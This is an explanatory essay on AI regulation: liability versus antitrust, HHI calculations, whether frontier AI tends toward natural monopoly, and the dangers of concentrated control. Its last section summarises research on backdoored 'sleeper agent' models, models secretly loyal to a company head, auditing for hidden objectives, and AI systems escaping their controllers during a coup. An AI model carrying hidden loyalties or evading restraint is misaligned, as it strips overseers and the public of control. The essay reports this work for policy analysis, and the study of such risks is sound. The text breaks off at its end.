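# Harm-based and market-based regulation of AI: preventing monopoly control by one or two companies

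## Two ways to regulate AI: punish specific harms or keep the market competitive

AI regulation consists of the laws, agency rules and court decisions that govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. It became a pressing matter for governments after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only a few companies train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Some worries about these companies concern what their systems do. For example, a chatbot may encourage a suicidal user to self-harm, or an image generator may produce sexual pictures of a real person. Other worries concern who controls the systems. If one or two companies owned a technology on which much of the economy and the state relied, they could set its price, decide who may use it, and gain power over people that courts and elections might fail to limit. This danger is called concentration of power, and it involves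 more than a large market share.

Harm-based regulation acts against specific harms after they occur. Market-based regulation here means keeping AI markets competitive through antitrust cases, merger control and rules on access, so that one or two companies don't control the technology. It does not mean leaving companies unregulated, nor does it refer to tradable pollution permits, which economists also call market-based regulation. Much of the public debate about AI has concerned a third approach, safety rules that companies must meet before any harm occurs.

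### Rules against specific harms

An injured person can sue under product liability law, which makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the injury it caused. Public authorities can use consumer-protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general takes action against a company that has deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. A legislature can also pass a law aimed at one injury, such as a ban on publishing AI-made sexual images of real people. Such a law binds companies from then on, but it counts as harm-based because lawmakers write it in response to an injury they have already seen.

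Liability compensates victims, and economists also value it as a deterrent. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains the deterrent effect with a simple model. A company spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, the company pays *h* whenever it causes an accident, so its expected cost is that same sum and it chooses that level of care. Under the more common negligence rule, the company pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. It meets the standard because doing so costs less than paying for the harm. If the court has set the standard correctly, the company again takes the best level of care.

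The two rules differ in how much of an activity they allow. Under negligence, a company that has met the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to limit how much of the activity it does. Shavell notes that the same problem arises with any conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as research and development. A chatbot developer could therefore take all the care a court would require and still release its product to far more people than the remaining risk would justify.

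### Rules for a competitive market

Applying competition law to AI requires a description of the market. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers, called the AI stack. The bottom layer is hardware, mainly the specialised chips that do the calculations. The second is cloud computing, the data centres and networks that companies rent. The third is the models, along with the data that go into them and the channels through which outsiders access them. The top layer is applications, the products people use. When the paper was written, a question typed into ChatGPT was answered using OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

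A company that is strong in a lower layer can use its position against rivals in higher layers. A cloud provider with its own AI model might charge competing model developers more for computing power, or serve them last in a shortage. Lawyers call it foreclosure when a firm shuts rivals out by denying them an input, a group of customers or a distribution channel that it controls.

Antitrust law offers two tools against this. In a monopolisation case, the government or an injured rival asks a court to stop a dominant company from excluding competitors. The plaintiff has to prove that the company won or kept its position by improper means, because American law does not forbid dominance itself. Merger control lets the authorities examine a takeover and go to court to block it, usually before the deal closes.

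Three further tools come from the law of railways, telephone networks and other utilities:

- Structural separation bars a company from a line of business. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry goods from companies in which they held a stake, with one exception, and so had no business of their own to favour.
- Non-discrimination duties let a company run both businesses but oblige it to serve competitors on the same terms as itself. Regulators historically enforced this by making firms publish their prices and charge no others.
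- Interoperability rules oblige a company to let other firms' products connect with its own, which makes it easier for newcomers to use key resources and for customers to switch supplier.

Narechania and Sitaraman see most promise in separating cloud computing from the layers above it. A regulator can see whether a cloud company owns a model business, but would have to watch the company's daily conduct to prove that it gave that business slightly better service. Because a cloud company with no model of its own could still overcharge some customers and turn others away, Narechania and Sitaraman would add non-discrimination duties to separation.

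### Advance safety rules

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of the third approach. It came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including certain systems that score people on their social behaviour. A company that sells AI for a use on the Act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applications, must assess and document the risks, provide for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules before it goes on sale. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks. A company that ignores these duties faces a fine even if nobody has been harmed.

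Advance safety rules therefore target injuries, as lawsuits do, but apply before harm occurs, as access rules for utilities do. They can also weaken competition, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and paperwork over many more customers than a small one can. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to serve the firms they regulate, for example by imposing costs that only large incumbents can bear. Narechania and Sitaraman, who generally favor regulation, acknowledge that complying with a licensing requirement for everyone who uses AI through the cloud or model layer could raise barriers to entry.

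### Shavell's four tests

The question of whether the law should wait for harm or impose duties beforehand is decades older than modern AI. In the standard treatment, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice depends on four factors.

The first is knowledge. If companies understand a risk better than officials do, liability is attractive, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will act on what it knows, while an official with poor information may demand too much care or too little. Victims' knowledge also matters. In his 2008 account, Shavell observes that liability works well when victims can see how the harm came about, and that regulation works better when only a public effort would reveal it. AI developers know their own models better than any agency does, although even they discover some abilities only after release. Victims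 of AI vary in how much they can find out. The parents of a teenager who confided in a chatbot can read the conversation, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved.

Liability also deters a company less when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. It is worth buying because it saves $5 million in expected harm. But a company with only $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it just $500,000 in expected damages, and it won't buy it. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and it means that liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest. Shavell's remedies include safety regulation and minimum asset requirements for anyone carrying on a dangerous activity.

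An injurer may also never be sued, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm to its source. Shavell's remedy is to raise damages to *h/q*, where *h* is the harm and *q* is the probability of having to pay. If only one injurer in four has to pay, for example, damages of four times the harm restore the right incentive. The previous difficulty limits this remedy, since higher damages do not further deter a company that could not have paid the original sum.

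Finally, the two systems differ in what they cost to run. Liability can save money because courts act only when someone has suffered harm, while inspectors must check the careful and the careless alike. But each case is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs average a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Some victims never sue because their loss is smaller than the cost of going to court, even where a trivial precaution would have prevented it. Small injuries spread over many users of an AI product could easily go without a lawsuit for this reason.

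Shavell concluded that societies were broadly sensible to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious dangers to health and the environment directly. In the model in his companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), using both together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

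Shavell's tests concern accidents, not who controls the market. A monopolist that pays every judgment in full passes them as well as a competitive firm would. The ability-to-pay test even favours large firms, because a richer company has more to lose in court, and a minimum asset requirement would exclude small firms by design. A government that followed the tests closely could therefore make AI safer while reducing the number of companies that supply it.

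### Competition rules in advance, or antitrust suits later

Market-based regulation also involves a choice between acting early and acting late. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that antitrust suits are valuable but will come too late and fail too often to keep AI competitive, and that governments should adopt rules on market structure in advance.

Part of their case rests on American court decisions. A company engages in predatory pricing when it sells below cost until a rival gives up and then raises its prices. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show that the company was likely to recover its losses afterwards, which is hard to prove in a new industry. A price squeeze occurs when a company that supplies its own competitors charges them so much that they cannot match its retail price. Internet providers accused AT&T of this, and in 2009 the Court rejected the claim because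 AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share something that rivals need and cannot reproduce, which might include a large cloud network. But in 2004 the Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine, and it declined to do so then.

A case can also take years, during which customers come to rely on the dominant supplier and competitors close, and a court cannot easily reverse either. Each judgment binds only the company that was sued, so the agencies, which are short of staff and money, must start again with the next one. Private plaintiffs might fill the gap, but a firm in the AI stack often depends on the company it would have to sue. Narechania and Sitaraman add a political reason, known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is young, governments hold back because they know too little about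 it, and by the time they know enough, the industry has the influence to block them.

They answer the objection that AI changes too fast for rules by arguing that models change quickly but the industry's structure does not, because it follows from the cost of chips, data centres and training. Narechania had already argued that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. They answer the objection that rules discourage invention with the example of the internet, where separation and non-discrimination rules for the companies that carried the traffic helped a wide variety of online services to grow.

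They also expect competition to give some protection against ordinary harms. If one company dominated software for diagnosing cancer because it alone held the necessary data, it could neglect the accuracy of its product, and hospitals would have no other supplier. This argument is sound only if buyers can tell a good product from a bad one. In Shavell's account of product liability, customers pay less for a risky product only if they know about the risk. Competition also does little for people who aren't buying the product, such as the victim of a fraud that someone else commits with an AI tool, because they don't choose the supplier.

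The legal half of this case is stronger because it relies on court judgments that anyone can read. The claim that the industry's structure is stable holds up better for chips and cloud computing than for models. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, Sitaraman acknowledged that the model layer was more competitive than the layers beneath it, and that DeepSeek had matched or beaten the American leaders with a fraction of their resources. Rules made in advance can also be mistaken, and Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that a badly aimed one may keep newcomers out. They would not separate chips from cloud computing for now, because combining the two may bring real benefits.

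### Sacks's "Goldilocks" argument

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, argued that competition was already preventing a monopoly in AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes his post on X at length. He wrote that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, and that the country had so far avoided "a monopolistic outcome that vests all power and control in a single entity", despite some people's fears that one model would pull ahead and dominate everything. He expected open-source models to take a large role by offering 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and many specialised applications to share the gains. He cautioned that the race was highly dynamic and that "this could change".

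Sacks counted companies in one layer of the AI stack, which explains most of his disagreement with Narechania and Sitaraman. All five companies could compete fiercely and still buy chips from one designer and rent computing power from the same few cloud providers. Open-source models do not remove this dependence, since running one still requires chips and a data centre. Narechania and Sitaraman add that large firms have used open software to extend their reach, as Google did with its Android phone system.

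The post also did not explain what would keep the number at five. Competition can unseat leading companies, and Axios recalled that Google displaced the seemingly settled leaders in internet search. But competition can also end in takeovers, or with companies running out of money and failing. The number of competitors doesn't show their relative sizes, either. A market split equally among five firms is very different from one in which one firm has 80 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each.

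### Measuring concentration: the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Competition authorities deal with the problem of size through the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms, in percentage points. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A pure monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and two equal firms score 5,000. Take a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

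40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, their separate squares of 400 and 100 are replaced by 30², or 900, so the index rises by 400 to 3,400. In general, a merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, here 2 × 20 × 10.

In the United States, the FTC and the Department of Justice use the index to decide which mergers to presume unlawful. Under their Merger Guidelines of December 2023, the presumption applies when a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The merger in the example easily exceeds both HHI thresholds but narrowly misses the share threshold, at exactly 30 per cent. Global Legal Post reports that the two agencies jointly decided to keep the guidelines in 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration,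 and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* still presents them as the agencies' guidelines.

The threshold is strict. A speaker whose remarks ION Analytics reported said it could lead the agencies to challenge mergers that reduce six equal firms to five, which they had rarely done outside the energy sector. Six equal firms score about 1,667, and a merger of two of them raises the score to about 2,222, which is above the threshold. Exceeding the threshold does not make a merger illegal, however. The agencies must decide to sue, the companies may argue that new competitors would soon appear, and a court makes the final decision. Global Legal Post describes the current enforcers as friendly to deals, so they may challenge fewer mergers even though the threshold is unchanged.

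The agencies also need to learn of a deal in time. Companies must notify them in advance only if the deal is worth more than a threshold, which the FTC raised to $133.9 million from February 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces New HSR Notification Thresholds for 2026* (2026). For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, whether companies must notify also depends on their size. After notifying, they must wait 30 days while an agency does its first review.

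The HHI measures concentration within a single market, which is an important limitation for AI. The result depends on how officials define that market, and a market for all chatbots will look less concentrated than one for frontier models alone. The HHI would also stay the same in both markets if a cloud company with no model of its own bought a model developer, even though the buyer could then deny computing power to the developer's rivals.

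One kind of regulation can also succeed while the other fails. A family may win compensation from a company for a death, yet the company may still dominate its market. A regulator may block the takeover of a competitor while both firms keep selling the same unsafe product. So each lawsuit, statute, merger review and access rule that governments have applied to AI since 2023 should be judged by what it prevented, what it missed and whether it changed who controls AI.

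## Is the market for the strongest AI models heading towards one or two suppliers?

Market shares, and the HHI calculated from them, describe a market as it is today. A government that wants to act before a monopoly forms also needs to know where the market is heading. For frontier models, the debate is mostly about how much it costs to train a model, how little it then costs to run, and how cheaply a rival can build a comparable one.

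### Why AI might be a natural monopoly

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains how economies of scale favour large suppliers. A developer has to pay for computing power, data and expert staff before its model can answer any questions. The paper cites an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Each answer after that costs very little, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows. A newcomer must therefore win many customers before it can match the incumbent's costs.

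AI also has economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. With small adjustments, the same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. A firm that has paid for one strong model can therefore enter many industries at little extra cost, and Vipra and Korinek thought AI companies might compete for the entire economy.

Being early helps too. The first company with a strong model can sign up customers, and it can secure chips and engineers while both are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected this advantage to last only if the company spent heavily on turning its model into products and getting them to customers. But they saw other obstacles for latecomers. Engineers take years to learn how to train a frontier model, the big technology companies hold data that nobody else has, and OpenAI had stopped publishing even the size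 of its models.

They concluded that the market for the most advanced models tends strongly towards natural monopoly. They thought a single producer would even be efficient in principle, because training several large models to do the same tasks duplicates the cost, but that producer would also gain a great deal of market power. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where developers can manage with older chips and more common skills.

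### A worked example

Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion, supplying each unit of use costs $1, and customers want 20 billion units. A firm's average cost per unit is $1 plus its training cost divided by the number of units it sells.

| Supplier | Training cost | Units sold | Average cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm serving everyone | $10bn | 20bn | $1.50 |
| Each of two equal firms | $10bn | 10bn | $2.00 |
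| A follower with a slightly weaker model | $1bn | 2bn | $1.50 |

The figures are invented, but $10 billion is plausible. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that spending on such training has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the cost would reach roughly $12 billion in 2027.

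In the example, two equal firms spend $40 billion to do what one could do for $30 billion. If their models are nearly identical, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1, the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At that price neither firm recovers its $10 billion, so eventually one of them gives up. The survivor can then raise its price, and a newcomer will hesitate to spend $10 billion because entering would start another price war. A price war today can therefore lead to a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of November 2024 was already close to Bertrand competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models.

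The follower spends a tenth as much on training, so it reaches the same average cost as the monopolist with a tenth of the customers. If it takes 2 billion units, the leader is left with 18 billion and its average cost rises to about $1.56. The leader then can't charge customers much more than $1.50 plus whatever extra they think the better model is worth. The market is still a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve everyone for $30 billion while the leader and follower together spend $31 billion. But the extra cost is now only $1 billion, and customers get a second supplier in return.

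How much a weaker model protects customers from high prices depends on how well it substitutes for the leader's. A law firm that would pay $10 for the best answer and $1 for the next best gets little protection, because the leader can charge it almost $9 more than the follower does. The disagreement about natural monopoly is largely about how close followers can stay to the leader and how much customers care about the remaining gap.

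### Goldstein and Salib's reply

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) answers the natural-monopoly argument most directly. It first argues that a large fixed cost deters competitors only if it is large relative to demand. If demand in the example rises to 200 billion units, one firm's average cost is $1.05, compared with $1.10 for each of two firms splitting the market equally. Goldstein and Salib repeat a guess that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and compare it with running costs of perhaps $5 billion a year and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

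This comparison probably makes their case look stronger than it is. Korinek and Vipra point out that most estimates of training cost cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. A frontier company also has to start paying for its next model almost as soon as it has released the last one. Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier companies lose a lot of money, and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But if a company must keep doing that research to stay at the frontier, it is a fixed cost too.

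Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that fast followers can match a leading model for much less money. They cite Epoch AI, a research institute, which found that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $10 billion model would cost a follower $5 billion after eight months and $1.25 billion after two years. A developer also has to multiply its computing power many times over to get a markedly better model, so a rival that spends far less ends up only a little behind. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway age in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months. A competitor could have built a second line a few years later for a fraction of the price, so the owner of the first line could not have overcharged for long.

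Goldstein and Salib's best example of fast entry is DeepSeek. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that now DeepSeek has done the research, anyone can repeat the result for about $5 million. They overstate the speed a little by putting DeepSeek's entry a year after GPT-4's release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 21 months earlier.

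Narechania makes a different argument for monopoly, based on user data: a popular AI product collects more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, until nobody can catch up. Goldstein and Salib answer that since late 2024 developers have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The scarce input is well-designed problems and practice environments, and chat logs contribute little. Giving users' preferences too much weight can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data might matter again if models learn practical trades by guiding people through real jobs. Their reply is stronger against Narechania than against Vipra and Korinek, who already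 considered these effects minor in 2023 and based their argument on costs.

Goldstein and Salib also note that AI products differ. Some customers prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and some pay for both. Even a supplier with the lowest costs would therefore struggle to satisfy everyone.

Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be good for customers. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that innovation is greatest where companies face enough competition to need new ideas and have enough protection to profit from them. Patents rest on the same reasoning. About four companies work at the frontier, and Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the best number. A company with a new leading model can charge a high price for some months, until followers erode its profits and it has to innovate again.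 *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison 2026) similarly rejects the claim that a few dominant firms will stifle innovation.

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would oppose the traditional remedy, in which the government accepts a single supplier and controls its prices and quality. They argue that nobody can predict which research will succeed, and that the only way to find out is to let many companies make expensive bets. They doubt that a publicly funded competitor would add much to existing private investment. They suggest that the best policy for now may be to do nothing.

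That advice is more persuasive against price controls than against the separation and non-discrimination rules that Narechania and Sitaraman favour. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that measures meant to increase competition fit their analysis, but say little about them. Their optimism also depends on competitors staying close behind the leader. If one company pulled ahead for years, perhaps because its models were improving themselves, its profits would no longer be a short-lived reward.

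### Revenue: from one leader to two

According to the market estimate that Korinek and Vipra use, OpenAI had 39 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, had 30 per cent, and Google had 7 per cent. If OpenAI and Microsoft were counted as one supplier, they would have contributed 4,761 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, far more than the 1,800 above which the American merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated. But the market was worth only about $3 billion.

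The revenue figures for 2026 are much larger, and OpenAI now has a rival of similar size. Anthropic made its accounts public in October in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue for the first half of the year, along with a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is a poor guide to how the business is doing, because most of it reflects a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into Anthropic shares, according to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), put the company's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

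Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $4.7 billion for the first. The first-quarter figure is an annual rate of about $19 billion, while The Information reported early in March that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion. By this rough comparison, Anthropic was already earning about three-quarters as much as OpenAI in the spring, and its revenue then grew very fast.

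These figures support Goldstein and Salib's point about the size of the market. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was nearly fifteen times that of a year earlier, while spending on frontier training has grown about threefold a year. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but at that rate revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a price war in which no company can cover its costs. But adjusted margins leave out some expenses, and one good quarter doesn't show that two or more companies can make a profit every year.

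The companies also differ in their customers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, by a count that Goldstein and Salib cite. Anthropic is strongest among businesses, and more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September. Google's customers are harder to classify because its AI unit belongs to Alphabet and much of its AI reaches people inside search, email and office software.

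Judged by revenue, the market therefore looks less like a monopoly than it did in 2023. Revenue may be concentrating in two companies, with Google as a third whose AI revenue is hard to separate from its other revenue.

### The capability lead keeps moving

Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, as they acknowledged, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and several of those models were free to download. Their evidence was the LMSYS leaderboard, on which users compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, Google took it in early August, and OpenAI was back in first place by November, so the lead changed hands at least four times in eight months.

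The gaps between the leading models were also small. Users preferred the top model, from OpenAI, to the fourth, from Anthropic, only about 58 per cent of the time. xAI ranked third with a model it released 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. But this kind of leaderboard records what users like in everyday requests, and may understate differences on the hardest tasks, where a business would pay most for the best model.

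Prices fell at the same time. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable successor, GPT-5, when it came out in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib say that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model in the past two or three years.

The lead was still unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models worked less well in practice, while OpenAI's Astra impressed users. He also mentions other explanations, including seasonal demand, and expects growth to pick up again. Still, if falling behind did slow Anthropic's growth within months, that suggests its customers are not locked in.

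Open-weight models trail the strongest models. Goldstein and Salib say that Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and others regularly publish models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier. The source they cite dates from November 2024, so it is better evidence for the GPT-4 generation than for the models of late 2026. A six-month lag is also a bigger gap when progress is faster. And a nearly equal model does not automatically win customers. Goldstein and Salib cite a January 2026 article by Brian Eastwood on why companies don't use open models more widely, despite their benefits.

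### Chips and clouds

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and they do not predict how the leading companies there will fare. Korinek and Vipra report an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. That share alone would put the HHI at 9,604 or more out of a possible 10,000. The estimate is old and covers only graphics chips, so it leaves out the processors that Google designs for itself. AMD, Intel and Google have been trying to break into the market, but Nvidia's profit margins were still high when Goldstein and Salib wrote.

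Manufacturing is another bottleneck. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, depends on ASML, a Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print the finest circuits. Goldstein and Salib name TSMC and ASML as companies that might capture the gains from AI even if competition prevents model developers from doing so.

The cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon and Google also own stakes in companies that make the models. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib leave such links between layers out of their analysis on the grounds that the resulting market power is hard to predict. They have a point, since Google entered the chip business partly by making chips for its own needs, and that weakened Nvidia. But their conclusion, like Sacks's count of five competitors, is open to the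 objection that it covers only one layer.

### If the boom ends in a bust

Fast followers and new entrants need investors, and a financial crash could drive those investors away. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes this argument in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), warning that a bust like the one that hit American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He had argued in an earlier article, summarised by PYMNTS, that AI was already consolidating around companies that control data, computing power and distribution.

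Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes the precedent of the American railways. A financial panic struck in 1873, and the industry then consolidated until, early in the twentieth century, just seven groups of financiers had control of about two-thirds of the track.

The cost example shows how this could happen in AI. If demand halves to 10 billion units, average cost rises to $2.00 for a single firm and $3.00 for each of two equal firms. The single firm's cost advantage doubles from 50 cents to a dollar per unit. The weaker firm runs out of money, and the stronger one can buy its model, engineers and customers for much less than they cost to assemble. An official who blocks the purchase may be blamed when the weaker firm closes anyway.

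Several observers think a bust is plausible. In an April interview for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator compared a forecast of $5 trillion in AI investment by 2030 with revenue in the tens of billions. Revenue has grown quickly since then, and he admitted that he could be wrong about how fast businesses adopt AI. But spending commitments have grown too. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and that it holds $131 billion. In October 2026, as investors sold AI shares, estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. *Of Miracles and Moats*, from the investor newsletter Not Boring, describes a scenario in which slower growth and these commitments force Anthropic to sell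 itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple.

The likely buyers would also suffer in a crash. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in a single quarter. Sharma fears that such cross-holdings would spread one company's failure to others, and wants antitrust authorities to unwind them before a crash. But Amazon and Google have large businesses outside AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic lack, so they would be better placed to be the buyers.

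Unlike a bankrupt railway, an open-weight model can be copied, so anyone with enough computing power can keep running it after its developer has closed. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight research could remain useful after an AI bubble if regulation supports it. But a published model doesn't improve itself, and without investors fewer companies could pay to train the next one.

### Chips, models and the companies that collect the money

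The evidence up to late 2026 is against a single supplier of frontier models. About four companies have held the lead, none has kept it for long, and several more stay close behind. Two suppliers is more realistic than one, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic can now spend much more than other independent developers. A bust could reduce the number of competitors faster than economies of scale, which act gradually. Concentration is clearer in the layers beneath the models, where chip design and manufacturing already depend largely on one company each, Nvidia and TSMC, and a few large firms dominate cloud computing.

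Capability and revenue can concentrate at different rates. Many developers may know how to build a model nearly as good as the best, while two companies sign most of the contracts. The other developers limit what those two can charge but don't necessarily take their customers.

A few AI companies could be very powerful even if competition kept prices low. Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 that each have revenue of $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 per cent of it as profit because competition is fierce. These companies would have no market power in the economist's sense, but together they would run about 6 per cent of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib call them "immensely powerful".

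## How control of AI by one or two companies could become dangerous

People who fear a catastrophe from concentrated control of AI are worried about something worse than a dominant company overcharging its customers, which can go on for decades without threatening anybody's political rights. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, tries to define this greater danger. It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get the outcome one wants even when others resist. Under its definition, extreme concentration occurs when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

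A company may gain power and never use it against anyone, or a government may abuse AI and then lose an election. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power needs to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

### Seizing power without supporters

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs other people's help, and those people may refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI more capable than people across most tasks could remove this protection, allowing a very small group, or one person, to take power even in an established democracy.

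A general or head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about companies, whose chief executives currently need boards and senior managers to go along with their plans.

The head of an AI company could also build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service, and later carry out the company head's orders. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which makes it plausible that a hidden loyalty could survive it too. An engineer or an outside hacker could also plant such a backdoor, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out,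 so the company's leaders might not know about it.

Finally, a few people in a company or government could keep for themselves models that are far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and planning. They could use these models to build power until they could stage a coup.

All three scenarios assume that AI can do the work of the people whose refusal would stop a coup today, that it will obey the plotter, and that nobody else has AI good enough to detect or resist the plot. Market concentration mainly affects detection and resistance. If one developer supplies the army, the police and the auditors who check them, a loyalty hidden in its models could be present in all three. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to share their strongest systems with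 several outside parties, and auditors to look for hidden loyalties.

How well such audits work depends on the auditors' access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

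The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the AI would obey. An AI system strong enough to take over a country on someone's orders might not hand the country over afterwards. This makes a coup riskier for the plotter but no safer for anyone else, because the attempt would put weapons and public offices under the control of systems that nobody could restrain.

### A lead that widens itself

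A developer can keep exclusive capabilities only while it is well ahead of its competitors, and so far no company has had the most advanced AI for long. A lead could last longer if AI sped up AI development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a firm is four months ahead, meaning that its rival would need four months to reach the point where the leader is today. The leader's models then let it do research twice as fast. Over the next year the leader does 24 months of research, measured at the old pace, while the rival does 12. The lead grows to 4 + 24 − 12 = 16 months. In general, a leader that starts *L* months ahead and works *s* times as fast as its rival is *L + (s − 1)t* months ahead after *t* months.

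The result depends on the rival staying slow for the whole year. In the table, the rival can speed up before the year ends. The figures are months of research at the old pace, counted from the rival's initial position.

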